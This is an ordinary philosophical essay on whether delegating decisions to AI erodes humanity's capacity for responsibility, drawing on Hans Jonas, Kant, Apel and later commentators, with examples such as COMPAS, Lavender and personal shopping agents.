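# Preserving humanity's capacity for responsibility when decisions are delegated to AI

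## Jonas's imperative and the delegation of decisions to AI

Delegation to artificial intelligence means letting an AI system make a decision, or prepare it so fully that the person in charge normally accepts the result. Much of the ethical debate concerns decisions that go wrong because the system is biased, mistaken or impossible to explain. If engineers fixed all of these faults and AI decided better than people do, would anything still be wrong with letting it decide? The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) did not write about today's AI systems, but one of his principles bears on this question. He held that people must not use their technical power in ways that destroy the future possibility of genuine human life.

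Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that giving high-stakes decisions to AI can wrong people even where human experts would agree with the result. On this view, a person who receives a life sentence or is refused life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who grasps what it means for that particular life. The judge or doctor also loses practice in taking responsibility. The opposing case is that a more accurate system would spare defendants the harm done by tired or prejudiced judges, so a judge who turns it down owes them a reason. Susienka notes that some people might even see a duty to delegate here, but disagrees with them. Susienka's argument rests on human dignity and on existing relationships, such as the one between a judge and a defendant, while Jonas looked much further ahead, to the people who will have to make decisions in later generations.

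### Jonas and the four wordings of the imperative

Jonas came from a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach and wrote his doctoral thesis under Martin Heidegger on the ancient religious movements known as Gnosticism. He left Germany in 1933, returned as a soldier in the British Army's Jewish Brigade, and then learned that his mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. From 1955 to 1976 he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. His work moved from Gnosticism to a philosophy of biology, and then to ethics. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, reports that Jonas saw the philosophy of biology as his main contribution and paid little attention to society as such. This limits his work's use here, because courts, firms and ministries do much of the delegating to AI, and anyone who applies Jonas to them has to add an account of institutions.

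Jonas's ethics first appeared in short form in the essay *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), which began as an address in Los Angeles in September 1972. Jonas argued that older ethics took human nature as fixed and the reach of human action as short. It judged an act by its effects nearby and soon after, and nobody was blamed for the remote effects of a well-considered act. Modern technology has changed this because its effects spread over the planet and over generations, and many of them are irreversible. The effects also accumulate, so later generations face situations for which earlier experience offers no lessons. The power to cause such effects grows faster than the ability to predict them. Jonas's examples were damage to the biosphere, the extension of life, the control of behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and genetic engineering.

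Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, covers the same ground in its first chapter. It then adds a metaphysical foundation, a theory of responsibility modeled on the parent and the statesman, and a long critique of utopianism. According to *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, the book sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, although academics have often dismissed Jonas's work. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes the book's opening pages, where Jonas calls modern people "captive beneficiaries" of their technology. The phrase fits delegation well, since people can benefit from delegating decisions to AI and still be unable to stop.

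Jonas stated the imperative in four ways. The positive form requires the effects of an action to be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", and the negative form rules out effects that are "destructive of the future possibility of such life". A plainer version is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." The most general version is to "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will" when making present choices.

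Jonas offered these as versions of one command, but they have different implications for delegation. The plain version, on its face, requires only that humanity survive. A population that AI systems fed, healed and governed well would meet that requirement, however little its members decided for themselves. Only the words "genuine" and "wholeness" add to it. Jonas did want more than survival, since in the same essay he calls for a mankind "worthy of the human name". To object to delegation even when it works well, one therefore has to show that judging, and answering for one's judgements, belongs to genuine human life. Jonas thought it does, in brief, because there can be no obligations without beings who are able to have them.

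### The contrast with Kant

Jonas explained his imperative by contrasting it with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that they could will as a universal law. Jonas read this as a test of logic that presupposes a community of rational agents, in which a maxim passes if all of them could follow it without contradiction. But the idea that humanity will one day end involves no contradiction, and neither does the idea that people now alive might secure their own happiness by making later people miserable or even preventing them from existing. Sacrificing the present for the future is just as consistent. The difference is that the series of generations continues if the present is sacrificed and stops if the future is. Jonas held that the command that the series ought to continue cannot be derived from any rule of consistency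 within it, and must have a metaphysical ground.

Unlike Kant's imperative, Jonas's requires the eventual effects of an act to be consistent with "the continuance of human agency in times to come". Kant's agent only imagines everybody acting in the same way, whether or not anybody will, whereas Jonas was concerned with the real effects of collective actions that become universal by their own momentum.

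A clerk in a benefits office who follows an AI system's advice changes very little, and can ask, as Kant would, whether all clerks could do the same. A ministry that installs the system in every office actually makes the practice general. Clerks who start work ten years later will learn their job under that practice, and may never learn to assess a claim without the system. Jonas's imperative applies to effects of this kind. He wrote that it "addresses itself to public policy rather than private conduct", so a person who lets an AI assistant pick a restaurant does not violate it.

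The responsibility then falls on governments, and Jonas doubted that they could meet it. He argued that representative government answers to present interests, whereas "the non-existent has no lobby". His point can be extended to AI, since current voters benefit from quick and accurate decisions while people who cannot vote yet bear part of any loss of skill.

Kant's ethics is more useful here than Jonas allowed. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant discusses a man who neglects his talents. He concedes that a world in which everyone did so could exist, but he rejects the maxim because a rational being necessarily wills the development of his abilities. A Kantian could object to a general surrender of judgement to AI on the same grounds. Jonas's imperative adds a concern for whether later people will still find conditions in which they can develop such abilities.

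### Four degrees of delegation

How much a person gives up by delegating a decision depends on how it is delegated. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines automating decisions as delegation by an agent capable of accountability. It separates cognitive delegation, in which the machine draws inferences, from executive delegation, in which it makes choices. On this account, delegation is ideal only if every delegated task serves the person's goal in the way that person intends. The person then still controls the outcome, though indirectly. When considering responsibility, it is useful to divide delegation further by who makes the final decision.

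At the lowest degree of delegation, the AI informs a person by collecting or condensing facts, and the person weighs them. For example, an app reports changes in a patient's health to a doctor, or an AI assistant summarises a long case file. The doctor still decides, but using facts the software has selected.

At the next degree of delegation, the AI makes recommendations. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend, gives American judges a number to consider among other factors. Susienka points out that nobody meant judges to rely on the score alone, but that in practice they frequently have. This can happen because, as Buddeberg writes in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, a system that analyses and structures the data for a moral decision may come to look like the authority responsible for the outcome.

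Other systems decide subject to veto. A personal agent, a program that acts through its owner's accounts, works this way if it sends the emails it drafts or buys what it puts in a shopping basket unless the owner stops it. A recommendation takes effect only when somebody agrees to it, but under a veto silence counts as agreement, even when the owner is busy or asleep.

At the highest degree of delegation, the AI decides alone, as a driverless taxi does at every junction. The same personal agent does so once its owner switches off the confirmation step. It then sends the email and makes the purchase, and the owner finds out afterwards.

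The example of the personal agent shows that a person can move from one degree of delegation to another by changing a setting, with no advance in technology. People can also move without changing anything, because a recommendation that nobody ever rejects is in effect a decision. Human review can become a formality in the same way.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility*, Wojewoda (2025) gives a different scale of machine autonomy, based on who sets the goals. At the lower end, people fix both the goal and the way to reach it. Further up, they fix only general objectives and the machine chooses the means. At the top, the machine defines its own tasks and people deal with the results. A machine can rank differently on the two scales. For example, an agent told to keep a household in groceries may buy everything without help, but its owner has still set the goal.

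A lower degree of delegation can be more serious than a higher one. The owner of the shopping agent can stop using it tomorrow because he still knows how to shop. His delegation is revocable, meaning that he has kept the skill, knowledge and power to take it back in practice. If the doctors in a hospital could no longer read a scan without software that only recommends a diagnosis, they would still sign every report but would have no real alternative to the recommendation. The hospital case looks worse under Jonas's imperative, which concerns the future possibility of a certain kind of life.

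### Jonas in the literature on AI

Very little published work applies Jonas's imperative to the delegation of decisions, and most work that connects him or his contemporaries with AI addresses other questions. *Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy* (Morioka, 2023) draws on the philosophy of biology to discuss what intelligence in a machine would be. *AI and Human Responsibility* (Kuzmenko, Khalipova and Lesnikova, 2026) draws on twentieth-century humanists for arguments against treating instrumental reason, or reasoning about means to ends, as the whole of reason.

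Grunwald comes closer in *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the abstract of a talk. Grunwald recalls that Jonas saw the greatest ethical problem in technology that works, because people notice its unintended effects only gradually. For Jonas these effects were environmental. Grunwald expects the gradual effects of digitalisation and AI to fall on democracy, social cohesion, the labour market, individuality and people's image of themselves. These are the right areas to examine if the decisions themselves are good, but listing them does not show that anything in them has gone wrong.

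In *Réflexion sur la responsabilité de l'IA*, Ngono and Tambanga (2024) ask whether humanity should delegate part of its responsibility to AI, or hand over all of it. They start from a creation myth that Jonas told in *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*, in which God gives up his power so that the world can exist by itself, leaving human beings to care for it. They then ask whether AI might become responsible because humans are powerless, as humans became responsible because God was. They conclude that it does not, because AI cannot bear responsibility as Jonas understood it, and that the success of AI increases what humans have to answer for. This conclusion establishes who is responsible, but not whether they are still able to exercise that responsibility. People could have more to answer for and be less able to do so, if they no longer do the work through which they used to understand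 the decision.

Wojewoda has a similar worry, in an article that combines Jonas's ideas with those of Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who regards technology and its users as one system that people can still reshape. Wojewoda takes from Jonas the duty to think through harmful scenarios in advance and the idea that responsibility is asymmetrical. Nobody expects a machine to behave responsibly, so the people who design, train and supervise it answer for what it does. Wojewoda's central point is that intelligent machines increase causal power, the capacity to affect the world and the lives of others, but also separate people from the consequences of using it. This separation grows as the machines become more autonomous, until, Wojewoda claims, people lose the ability to analyse their own actions in moral terms. The claim updates Jonas's argument, which was about older machines.

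The article calls this loss adiaphorization, from the Greek for a morally indifferent act. An official decides according to technical rules, judges the result by its efficiency, and no longer sees a moral question in it. Wojewoda's chief example is Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. Wojewoda, citing reporting in +972 Magazine, writes that the army reduced human oversight to a minimum and kept using the program although it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

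The example is better evidence of the separation than of the loss of ability, because it shows that supervisors did not weigh individual cases, not that they no longer could. Adiaphorization is also older than AI. Wojewoda takes the concept from Zygmunt Bauman and finds a similar idea in Hannah Arendt, both of whom were writing about bureaucracies that ran on files and orders. *The crisis of individual responsibility in technological societies* argues that complex, interconnected systems also challenge Jonas's notion of responsibility. Designers, owners, supervisors and users share the causal power behind a program like Lavender, and none of them looks much like the parent or the statesman in his theory.

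The use of Lavender led to people being killed by mistake, so one can condemn it without appealing to Jonas. A program that made no mistakes would distance its users just as much from the consequences of their decisions, but no wrongful deaths would draw attention to that distance. Whether the distance would still be wrong depends on why people ought to remain responsible.

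## Why responsible beings must keep responsibility possible

Jonas held that people ought to remain responsible because responsibility would otherwise disappear from the world. In his 1973 essay, he stated this duty without deriving it. He wrote that earlier ethics had taken the presence of humans for granted, but that their presence had now "become an object of obligation". He admitted that he could not find a ground for such a norm, because modern science had taught people to see nature, and finally themselves, as free of value. He tried to supply that ground in *The Imperative of Responsibility* and returned to the problem in a 1992 collection of essays. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), an article by the philosopher Hiroshi Toya, reconstructs both versions of the argument.

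### The argument of 1979

Jonas did not number his steps, but the argument in the book comes to this:

1. The capacity for value is itself valuable.
2. Living things have this capacity, and because they are vulnerable they make a claim on others to let them exist.
3. The claim becomes a duty for a being that can perceive it and has power over the living thing.
4. Humans are the only known beings of this kind.
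5. The possibility of responsibility in the world therefore depends on humans, and it is the first thing for which they are responsible.

Jonas reached the first premise by comparing existence with nothingness. Only something that exists can be good or bad. Jonas preferred even a world with a great deal of evil to nothing, because good is at least possible there. He called the capacity for value "the value of all values". He also held that whatever is good in itself ought to exist, whether or not anyone wants it.

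The second premise comes from Jonas's philosophy of biology. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, an organism lasts only through metabolism, constantly replacing the matter in its body, and it dies when this stops. Toya had explained this part of the theory in an earlier Japanese article, *未来世代への責任と傷つきやすさ* ("Responsibility to Future Generations and Vulnerability"; 戸谷, 2015). Jonas argued that because an organism can always die, its own existence matters to it, and it acts to stay alive. Where there is a purpose, success is good and failure is bad, so Jonas concluded that value belongs to living nature and does not begin with human opinion.

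Jonas needed to show that purposes exist outside human minds, and Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, follows the examples he used. A hammer has a purpose, but only because people make it and use it for something. A cat that lies in wait for a mouse has an end of its own, although it need not picture that end in advance. Jonas then claimed to find purposes even in life without awareness. Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes this as a regressive method. Jonas started from the purposes people know in themselves and worked back to simpler forms of nature, assuming that nature makes no radical leaps.

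An organism's claim binds nobody until someone is in a position to respond to it. According to Jonas (1992), the organism must be vulnerable and must fall within someone's power, either by accident or because that person chose to put it there. A surgeon who has opened a patient's chest has a duty to that patient that a surgeon in another city does not. The being with power must also be able to perceive the claim. A wolf that kills a lamb does nothing immoral, because on Jonas's account the wolf cannot perceive that the lamb's life counts for anything apart from the wolf's own hunger. In Jonas's theory, the powerful have to justify themselves to the vulnerable. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, calls this a reversal of older theories, in which people had to justify themselves to the God, sovereign or law they were subject to.

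A being can perceive such a claim only if it can set its own interests aside, and Jonas thought that only humans can. If humans died out, other living things would still be vulnerable, but nobody would have a duty to them. Every particular responsibility therefore requires that beings capable of responsibility exist, so Jonas put preserving them first.

The conclusion covers more than survival. Theis quotes Jonas's rule that statesmen must do nothing that would prevent people like themselves from appearing in future, so that responsible action remains possible. A government could keep its population alive and healthy and still break this rule by leaving behind a country where nobody could learn to govern.

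### The argument of 1992

The later version is shorter and begins with responsibility itself. Jonas had already claimed in 1979 that a being who can have responsibility must have it; as Chernilo reports, the capacity alone is enough. In 1992 he applied the same thought to responsibility as a whole, arguing that anyone who has it has a duty to make it possible for others to have it later, "so that responsibility does not disappear from the world".

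The two versions can lead to different conclusions if machines can do the work. Suppose the only doctor on an island is about to retire. She ought to train a successor because the islanders will keep falling ill, but she would no longer have this reason if a machine could treat them just as well. One could read the 1979 argument in the same way: responsibility must continue because vulnerable beings will keep needing help, and any source of help will do. The 1992 argument rules out this reading because it makes responsibility itself something we are responsible for. On the island, medical responsibility would have ended, even if the machine kept the patients healthy.

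But a being that can have duties does not obviously have a duty to keep that capacity in the world. People who make promises must keep them, but it does not follow that they must preserve the practice of promising. Jonas needs the further premise that responsibility is good in itself. He could take it from the 1979 argument, since beings who can respond to value seem to have an especially high capacity for value. But then the later version, despite its different starting point, still rests on his metaphysics.

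### A duty to the Idea of Man

Jonas held that people owe this duty, strictly speaking, to the "Idea of Man," his term for what must continue to exist, rather than to future individuals. He reasoned that most duties between people depend on rights or reciprocity. I respect your rights and you respect mine, or I help you and may one day need your help. People who do not exist yet have no rights to assert and can do nothing for anyone now alive, so Jonas concluded that duties to the future need a foundation independent of both.

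A duty of this kind also avoids a problem that Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large changes in how a society lives affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century the population consists of people who would not have existed without those changes. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that the changes made them worse off. Suppose that a society hands all its important decisions to AI systems and that its great-grandchildren are content. It is hard to name anyone the society has harmed, but the duty Jonas describes can be violated without an individual victim. He also did not want to base it on a right of later people to be happy, because he thought happiness was too uncertain a concept.

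He concluded from this that humanity never has a right to commit suicide, even if an individual may, in some circumstances, have one. Nobody can obtain the consent of future people to their "nonexistence or dehumanization", he wrote, and to presume it would be almost insane. By including "dehumanization", he put the loss of something essential to human life beside the end of life itself. By extension, when decisions are delegated, a tired judge may resign and never decide another case, but a generation may not arrange things so that nobody after it is able to judge.

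But a duty to an idea can compete with duties to actual people. Chernilo asks how much sacrifice Jonas could demand of the living, particularly of those who already cannot lead a fully human life. Someone who waits years for a hearing that an AI system could hold tomorrow might ask the same question.

### From "is" to "ought"

Many modern philosophers hold that no statement about what exists can by itself establish what ought to exist. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century, and in 1903 G. E. Moore attacked a related mistake, which he called the naturalistic fallacy. Jonas seems to commit this fallacy when he argues that humans have a duty to protect organisms because organisms strive to stay alive.

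Jonas first replied that the objection assumes nature is free of value. He argued that this assumption is itself metaphysical and became dominant only in the modern era. The view that only science yields knowledge is also metaphysical, he said, since it is not a scientific finding. This reply is fair against someone who rejects all metaphysics on principle, but it does not show that Jonas's own metaphysics is better than the alternatives.

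Toya's 2015 article puts more weight on another reply: anyone who argues that living things have no purposes is a living thing pursuing a purpose, which contradicts the claim. This reply works against someone who denies that there are any purposes at all, but not against a biologist who accepts that people have purposes and doubts that bacteria do. It is also unclear how the goodness of life follows from its having purposes, an objection raised by Vittorio Hösle, another interpreter of Jonas. On Jonas's account, the parasite that causes malaria strives to live just as its host does, but the fact that survival is good for the parasite does not make it good that malaria exists.

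Jonas knew this was the weak point. He wrote that the capacity to have purposes is infinitely superior to purposelessness, and that people know this intuitively. According to Theis, he was unsure whether the statement was true by virtue of its concepts or was a further claim about the world. In a footnote he conceded that the argument was somewhat *ad hominem*, because it uses people's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible options. Theis concludes that Jonas postulated his theory of being rather than proving it. Jonas was also modest about the result, and in 1992 he called his theory one option.

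Burckhart (2012) argues in *Ethik der Verantwortung* that it is circular to derive a duty to take responsibility from an idea of what humans are, because the idea must already include responsibility. This objection succeeds against Jonas if he is addressing someone who doubts that people have any responsibilities, but few people who delegate decisions to AI have that doubt. A hospital director who installs a diagnostic system accepts that she has duties to patients. The open question is whether she also has a duty to keep later doctors able to take on such duties. Jonas can start from the duties she already accepts, but he still has to show why they extend that far.

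### The newborn as evidence

Jonas thought that "is" and "ought" visibly coincide in a newborn child. He wrote that its breathing alone obliges the people around it to take care of it: "Look and you know." One such case would be enough to refute the dogma that facts never contain obligations. The newborn suited his argument because it is alive, helpless and wholly in the power of others. Its parents also caused it to exist, and in his view they promised to look after it by doing so.

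*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that Jonas never explains why everyone should feel responsible when they see a newborn. If even one person could feel no responsibility, Toya argues, the theory would not be universally valid, and only people who feel responsible for future generations would be responsible for them. This objection demands too much, because a norm can be valid even for someone who doesn't feel it, just as red exists even though a colour-blind man can't see it. Jonas himself distinguished the validity of a norm from the feeling that moves people to follow it. He held that people can recognise a duty and ignore it, which is what makes it possible for them to be immoral.

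Toya's objection still exposes a difficulty. Jonas can say that the unmoved person is missing something only if he has some other reason to think the obligation exists, but he introduced the newborn to provide that reason. Evolution could also explain the feeling of obligation, since it would have favoured parents who felt bound to protect their infants whether or not any objective obligation existed.

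Even if the example is sound, it shows only a duty towards a child who already exists, while Jonas needs a duty to ensure that humanity continues. He agreed that a child has no right to come into being before it exists. He tried to extend the duty by arguing that humanity begins anew with every birth, so each birth also involves responsibility for humanity's continuation. But a couple can love the child they have without thinking they owe the world another. The example also leaves open who must give the care. An incubator meets some of a newborn's needs, and the child's breathing does not show that the rest must be met by a being who can answer for what it does.

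### Humans as the only bearers

Toya also charges Jonas with dogmatic humanism. Jonas's derivation depends on the claim that only humans can free themselves from their own interests, but he does not explain why no other living thing can. The charge has some force, since elephants and dolphins sometimes help injured companions. In his 1992 answer, Jonas only restated the claim more emphatically, saying that the human capacity for responsibility is more than an empirical finding because people recognise it at once as the distinguishing mark of their kind.

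Jonas could have defended the narrower claim that no other known being has responsibility in Burckhart's sense. Burckhart describes responsibility as the ability to justify one's actions and their consequences to others with reasons. An elephant may comfort another elephant, but no known animal explains why it helped one companion and left another. Jonas also called humans the only being "known to us" that can have responsibility, which allows that we may discover others.

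Jonas's argument depends on humans being the only bearers of responsibility. If an AI system could bear it too, responsibility would survive after humans had lost the capacity for it, and Jonas's reason for preserving that capacity would lose much of its force. His argument therefore relies on Ngono and Tambanga's conclusion that AI cannot bear responsibility as Jonas understood it.

### What the Idea of Man contains

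Dieter Birnbacher, reviewing the book in 1983, complained that the Idea of Man was unclear, and Theis makes the same complaint at greater length. Jonas writes of the "true" human being and of the human being "as such", but readers can only guess at what he means. Theis suspects that these phrases draw on the biblical teaching that God created humans in his own image, which would be awkward for an argument that claims to do without religion. He also asks who has the authority to say what a true human being is. A government that claimed this authority could condemn any way of life it disliked as a betrayal of humanity.

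One answer to Birnbacher comes from Jonas, who wrote that the important thing was to "keep open the horizon of possibilities" for humanity, and not to perpetuate a particular image of it. Another comes from Toya, who replies to Birnbacher directly and reads the Idea of Man as the idea of a being that exists as responsible. This reading fits the derivation, which uses no human quality except responsibility, and it gives a government much less to enforce, since it prescribes no religion, family life or kind of work. It also does not exclude infants or people with severe dementia from humanity, because the Idea describes what must remain possible for humankind, not what each individual must be capable of.

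The reading doesn't settle how many people must be able to bear responsibility. Suppose AI systems make every public decision on earth, while a few hundred engineers keep the skill and authority to overrule them. Responsibility still exists, so on a literal reading the first duty has been met, even though nearly everyone has lost their part in it. Jonas wanted more than survival and would probably have objected, but his derivation requires only that there be future bearers of responsibility and doesn't specify how many. An argument that starts from what each person is owed might answer this question better.

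### Apel's argument from discourse

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel shared Jonas's concern for the future but rejected the metaphysics on which Jonas based his ethics. He responded at length in a 1987 article, *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future*. According to Toya (2015), Apel objected to Jonas's metaphysics as a private decision that a sceptic had no reason to accept, rather than to metaphysics as such.

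Apel started instead from what people do when they argue. Anyone who seriously claims that a statement is true implies that others could examine the claim as equals and accept it without coercion. The speaker therefore appeals to an ideal community in which everyone can put forward reasons, even though every real community falls short of it. Someone who denies this still asks others to accept the denial, so the act of arguing contradicts the claim. From this Apel derived two duties. People must secure the survival of the human species as a real communication community, and they must work to make that community more like the ideal one. The second duty depends on the first and gives it its purpose. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* describes the result as a co-responsibility that actual participants in argument share with possible ones.

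The second duty requires more than survival, and it does so without relying on any claim about the value of life. Suppose AI systems kept a population safe, but its members stopped giving each other reasons about how to live. That would meet the first duty but not the second. Because the ideal community includes everyone who can argue, a few hundred competent engineers would not be enough to fulfill the second duty.

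In his only known reply, given in an interview, Jonas agreed that reading Kant in terms of a community of speakers improved the foundation of ethics, but said that this reading covered only rational beings who already exist. Apel answered that small children cannot argue either but will be able to later, so there is a potential reciprocity with them. His follower Dietrich Böhler extended this to future people and added that partners in argument have vulnerable bodies, so a duty to protect the conditions of argument includes a duty to protect nature. Toya objects that nobody can know in advance who will acquire the ability to argue, and that a theory built on equal partners cannot account for responsibility towards someone wholly outside one's own community. He also doubts that the wish to avoid contradicting oneself would move anyone to act.

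These objections matter less for delegation than for ecology, because the concern in delegation is whether later people can judge and give reasons, which is the subject of Apel's theory. A more troublesome weakness is that his argument does not clearly show that I must make sure others can argue after I have stopped. It shows only what I must accept while I am arguing. Jonas's step from having responsibility to preserving it has a similar gap.

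### A Kantian duty to preserve humankind

A Kantian can defend a similar duty without a theory of organisms. Kant treats rational beings as ends in themselves because they can act on laws they give themselves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that a person who kills himself removes morality from the world as far as he can. Applied to the whole species, this argument leads to a conclusion much like Jonas's, that if humanity destroyed itself, it would remove the only known beings to whom morality applies. Jonas was more lenient than Kant about individual suicide, but they would agree that humanity must not destroy itself.

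The Kantian argument is limited, however, because Kant treats humanity as an end that nobody may act against, not as a goal that people must maximize. The argument forbids killing and degrading people, but it is much less clear whether it forbids a generation from peacefully deciding to have no children. Jonas's metaphysics, if it were sound, would give a stronger objection to that decision.

Delegation does not usually raise that question, because later generations will exist either way, and present choices affect what they will be able to do. A weaker, conditional duty is enough: if there are people in future, those now alive must not leave them unable to judge and act for themselves. Chernilo thinks Jonas is closer to Kant than Jonas liked to admit, because he too wants later people to have the chance to become self-legislating. Chernilo cites Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment, in which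 Kant considers whether an assembly of clergy may swear an oath to an unalterable doctrine and so keep a permanent guardianship over the people. Kant calls this a crime against human nature, because one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge or correcting its errors. His objection applies even if the doctrine is true. By the same reasoning, people could object to placing public decisions permanently under an AI system even if all its decisions so far had been good.

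The conditional duty does not rely on value in nature or on the newborn as evidence, so it avoids most of the objections to Jonas. But it protects a slightly different capacity. In Jonas's derivation, responsibility begins with noticing, whereas Apel's theory protects the ability to argue and Kant's protects the ability to give oneself laws. A person might have both of these abilities and still fail to notice a helpless patient who depends on him.

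## What the capacity for responsibility consists of

To take responsibility for a helpless patient, a person has to notice him, have the power to help and some idea of what will help, be able to put him before her own convenience, and be willing to answer for what happens. An AI system could take over one of these parts and leave the others with her. To tell when delegation threatens the capacity for responsibility, we therefore need to know what it consists of. The best place to look is chapter 4 of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where Jonas separates two meanings of "responsibility" and builds his theory on one of them.

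### Accountability and care

In one sense, which Jonas found in the law, people are responsible for what they have done. Civil law makes people pay for damage, sometimes without any fault of their own, as when a superior answers for a subordinate. Criminal law punishes the deed itself, so a conspiracy is a crime even if the police stop it before anyone comes to harm. Jonas thought that morality presupposes this kind of accountability, but that accountability gives people no goals. It even gives them a reason to do little, because someone who does less, such as a surgeon who refuses every difficult operation, has less to answer for.

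In the other meaning, people are responsible for something in their care, and their duty concerns what they still have to do. Jonas explained this meaning by asking when an action is irresponsible. A gambler who stakes his own fortune is reckless, and one who stakes someone else's money commits a crime. If he has a family to support, staking even his own money is irresponsible, whether he wins or loses. A reckless driver likewise acts irresponsibly towards his passengers even if they arrive unharmed.

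In both examples, an action can be irresponsible without having bad results. A guardian who lets an untested program invest a child's inheritance acts irresponsibly even if the inheritance doubles in value. But he and the gambler are at fault because they risked something that another person depended on, and a program with a long record of investing better than people would remove most of that risk. The examples therefore do not show that relying on something reliable is irresponsible.

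In a note to *The Concept of Responsibility* (1981), Jonas explained that one word has both meanings because someone who takes charge of something can expect to answer later for what he did or failed to do in that role. But accountability can exist without care. If a legislature made a company liable for every mistake its diagnostic software makes, injured patients would always have somebody to sue. Nobody at the company would have these patients in their care, though, and this law would not require any doctor to look after them either.

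### The five components

Jonas discusses power, knowledge, feeling, freedom and accountability at different points in the chapter, and treating them as five components of one capacity is an interpretation. The essay by the Center for Humans and Nature instead lists sensory discrimination, emotional feeling, rational insight, will and bodily activity as requirements for responsibility. Someone living in isolation could have all of these, whereas the five components drawn from Jonas describe a person's relation to whatever depends on her, and delegation changes that relation.

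Without causal power, a person can feel concern but has no duty to act. Jonas's example of a ship's captain shows that the power that counts is power in the situation at hand. One passenger, a millionaire, is the shipping company's main shareholder and could dismiss the captain. The millionaire is more powerful in general, but the captain commands the ship and would be irresponsible to attempt a speed record against his own judgement because the millionaire wanted one. A doctor whose hospital expects her to follow diagnostic software is in the captain's position as long as she can refuse. If the hospital lets the software start treatment without her, she becomes more like a passenger, who may worry about the outcome but does not decide it.

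If a well-meaning person has power but does not know the consequences of using it, whether she helps or harms is a matter of luck. In his 1973 essay, Jonas wrote that people have a duty to acquire knowledge on the same scale as their power. Since they can never fully do so, they must also recognise how much they do not know. In chapter 4 of the book, Jonas wrote that Philip of Macedon correctly judged that he could defeat the Persian Empire but could not have foreseen what his success would lead to. Modern governments can analyse causes far better than Philip could. But Jonas left open whether their forecasts had become more reliable, because societies have also become more complex and people react to forecasts about themselves.

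When an AI system forecasts better than the official who uses it, she no longer holds most of the relevant knowledge herself. Jonas held that political leaders must answer for both their actions and the beliefs that justify those actions. Writing about Marxism, he said that no moral court would accept a politician's plea that history had acted through him. By extension, an official cannot excuse a decision by pointing out that the model predicted success. She does not have to be able to make the prediction herself, just as a captain can responsibly rely on weather forecasts without being a meteorologist. But the captain does need to know enough to tell when a forecast is probably wrong, and what to do if it is.

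Receptivity is the ability to feel that something vulnerable has a claim on us. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* quotes Jonas's remark that there would be no "thou shalt" without someone able to hear it. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, explains how Jonas departed from Kant, who had made reverence for the moral law the motive of moral action. Jonas replied that a being can inspire reverence but a law cannot. He added that even reverence may not lead to action, since someone can admire a forest and still watch it burn. People act on behalf of a thing only when they also feel responsible for it, a feeling that "binds this subject to this object".

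An official who lacks receptivity can still apply every rule correctly, but he may evict a family without it occurring to him that they have nowhere to go. Jonas also described irresponsibility that involves no decision. Parents can neglect a child through inattention, and he thought this especially dangerous because it is hard to trace to a particular act. Delegation can lead to similar neglect when software selects the cases an official sees, because nobody decides to ignore the rest. Receptivity does not require meeting people in person, however. Jonas accepted that a statesman acts for many people whom he will never know individually.

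The captain also needs the freedom to act against his own interest, since the millionaire can reward him for obeying and punish him for refusing. Someone without this freedom would do the right thing when it served their interest. Under good incentives, an observer might never notice the difference, but nobody could rely on such a person where the incentives did not apply. Toya concludes from Jonas's theory that future generations must have this freedom too. An employer who penalises staff for overruling an AI system does not quite take this freedom away, since they can still overrule it and accept the penalty, but few will do so for long.

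Jonas's discussion of Winston Churchill illustrates readiness to answer for the result. Churchill took over the British government in May 1940, when the situation looked desperate, and by his own account he slept soundly because he was sure he was the right man. Jonas pointed out that Churchill could have been wrong about himself. Later generations would then have found him guilty, and his sincerity would not have excused him. A leader without this readiness might still be kind and effective, but nobody could call him to account or correct him. Delegating decisions to AI makes it easier to avoid answering for them, because a minister can blame the software while its supplier blames the ministry's data, and both may believe what they say.

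### The parent and the statesman

Jonas took parents and statesmen as his two models of responsibility. Parents have their responsibility by nature and cannot resign from it. Statesmen choose to seek theirs, but once they have power they are as strictly bound as parents. Both are continuously responsible for the whole existence of those in their care and must keep asking what will come next. A captain, by contrast, only has to bring his passengers safely to port, whatever they plan to do there, and a doctor's responsibility ends with the treatment.

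A parent cannot calculate how a child will turn out, because the child will have a will of their own. Jonas called this freedom the greatest of all the unknowns. He concluded that anyone responsible for a whole life must prepare its future and keep it open, without trying to determine it. In the highest form of this responsibility, the parent gives up their claim over the person they helped to form. Upbringing therefore has a definite goal, the child's independence. Jonas wrote that this independence includes the capacity for responsibility, so the grown child has duties of their own.

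On Jonas's account, parents who make every important decision for their daughter until she is forty have failed, even if their decisions are excellent, leave her healthy and well off, and are all better than hers would have been. His account of upbringing is the part of the chapter most relevant to an AI system that decides well, although applying it to machines extends his argument.

A statesman cannot aim at a people's coming of age in the same way, because Jonas denied that peoples have a childhood. Stone Age adults had to meet the demands of their own lives, and he thought human beings had always been as complete as they are today. A government therefore has no grounds for treating citizens as minors who will be free later. The rule for statesmen that Theis quotes requires it to hand on the possibility of politics, including people able to govern. The Center for Humans and Nature reads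 Jonas more broadly, as requiring that people's capacities to care freely for themselves and the world stay intact.

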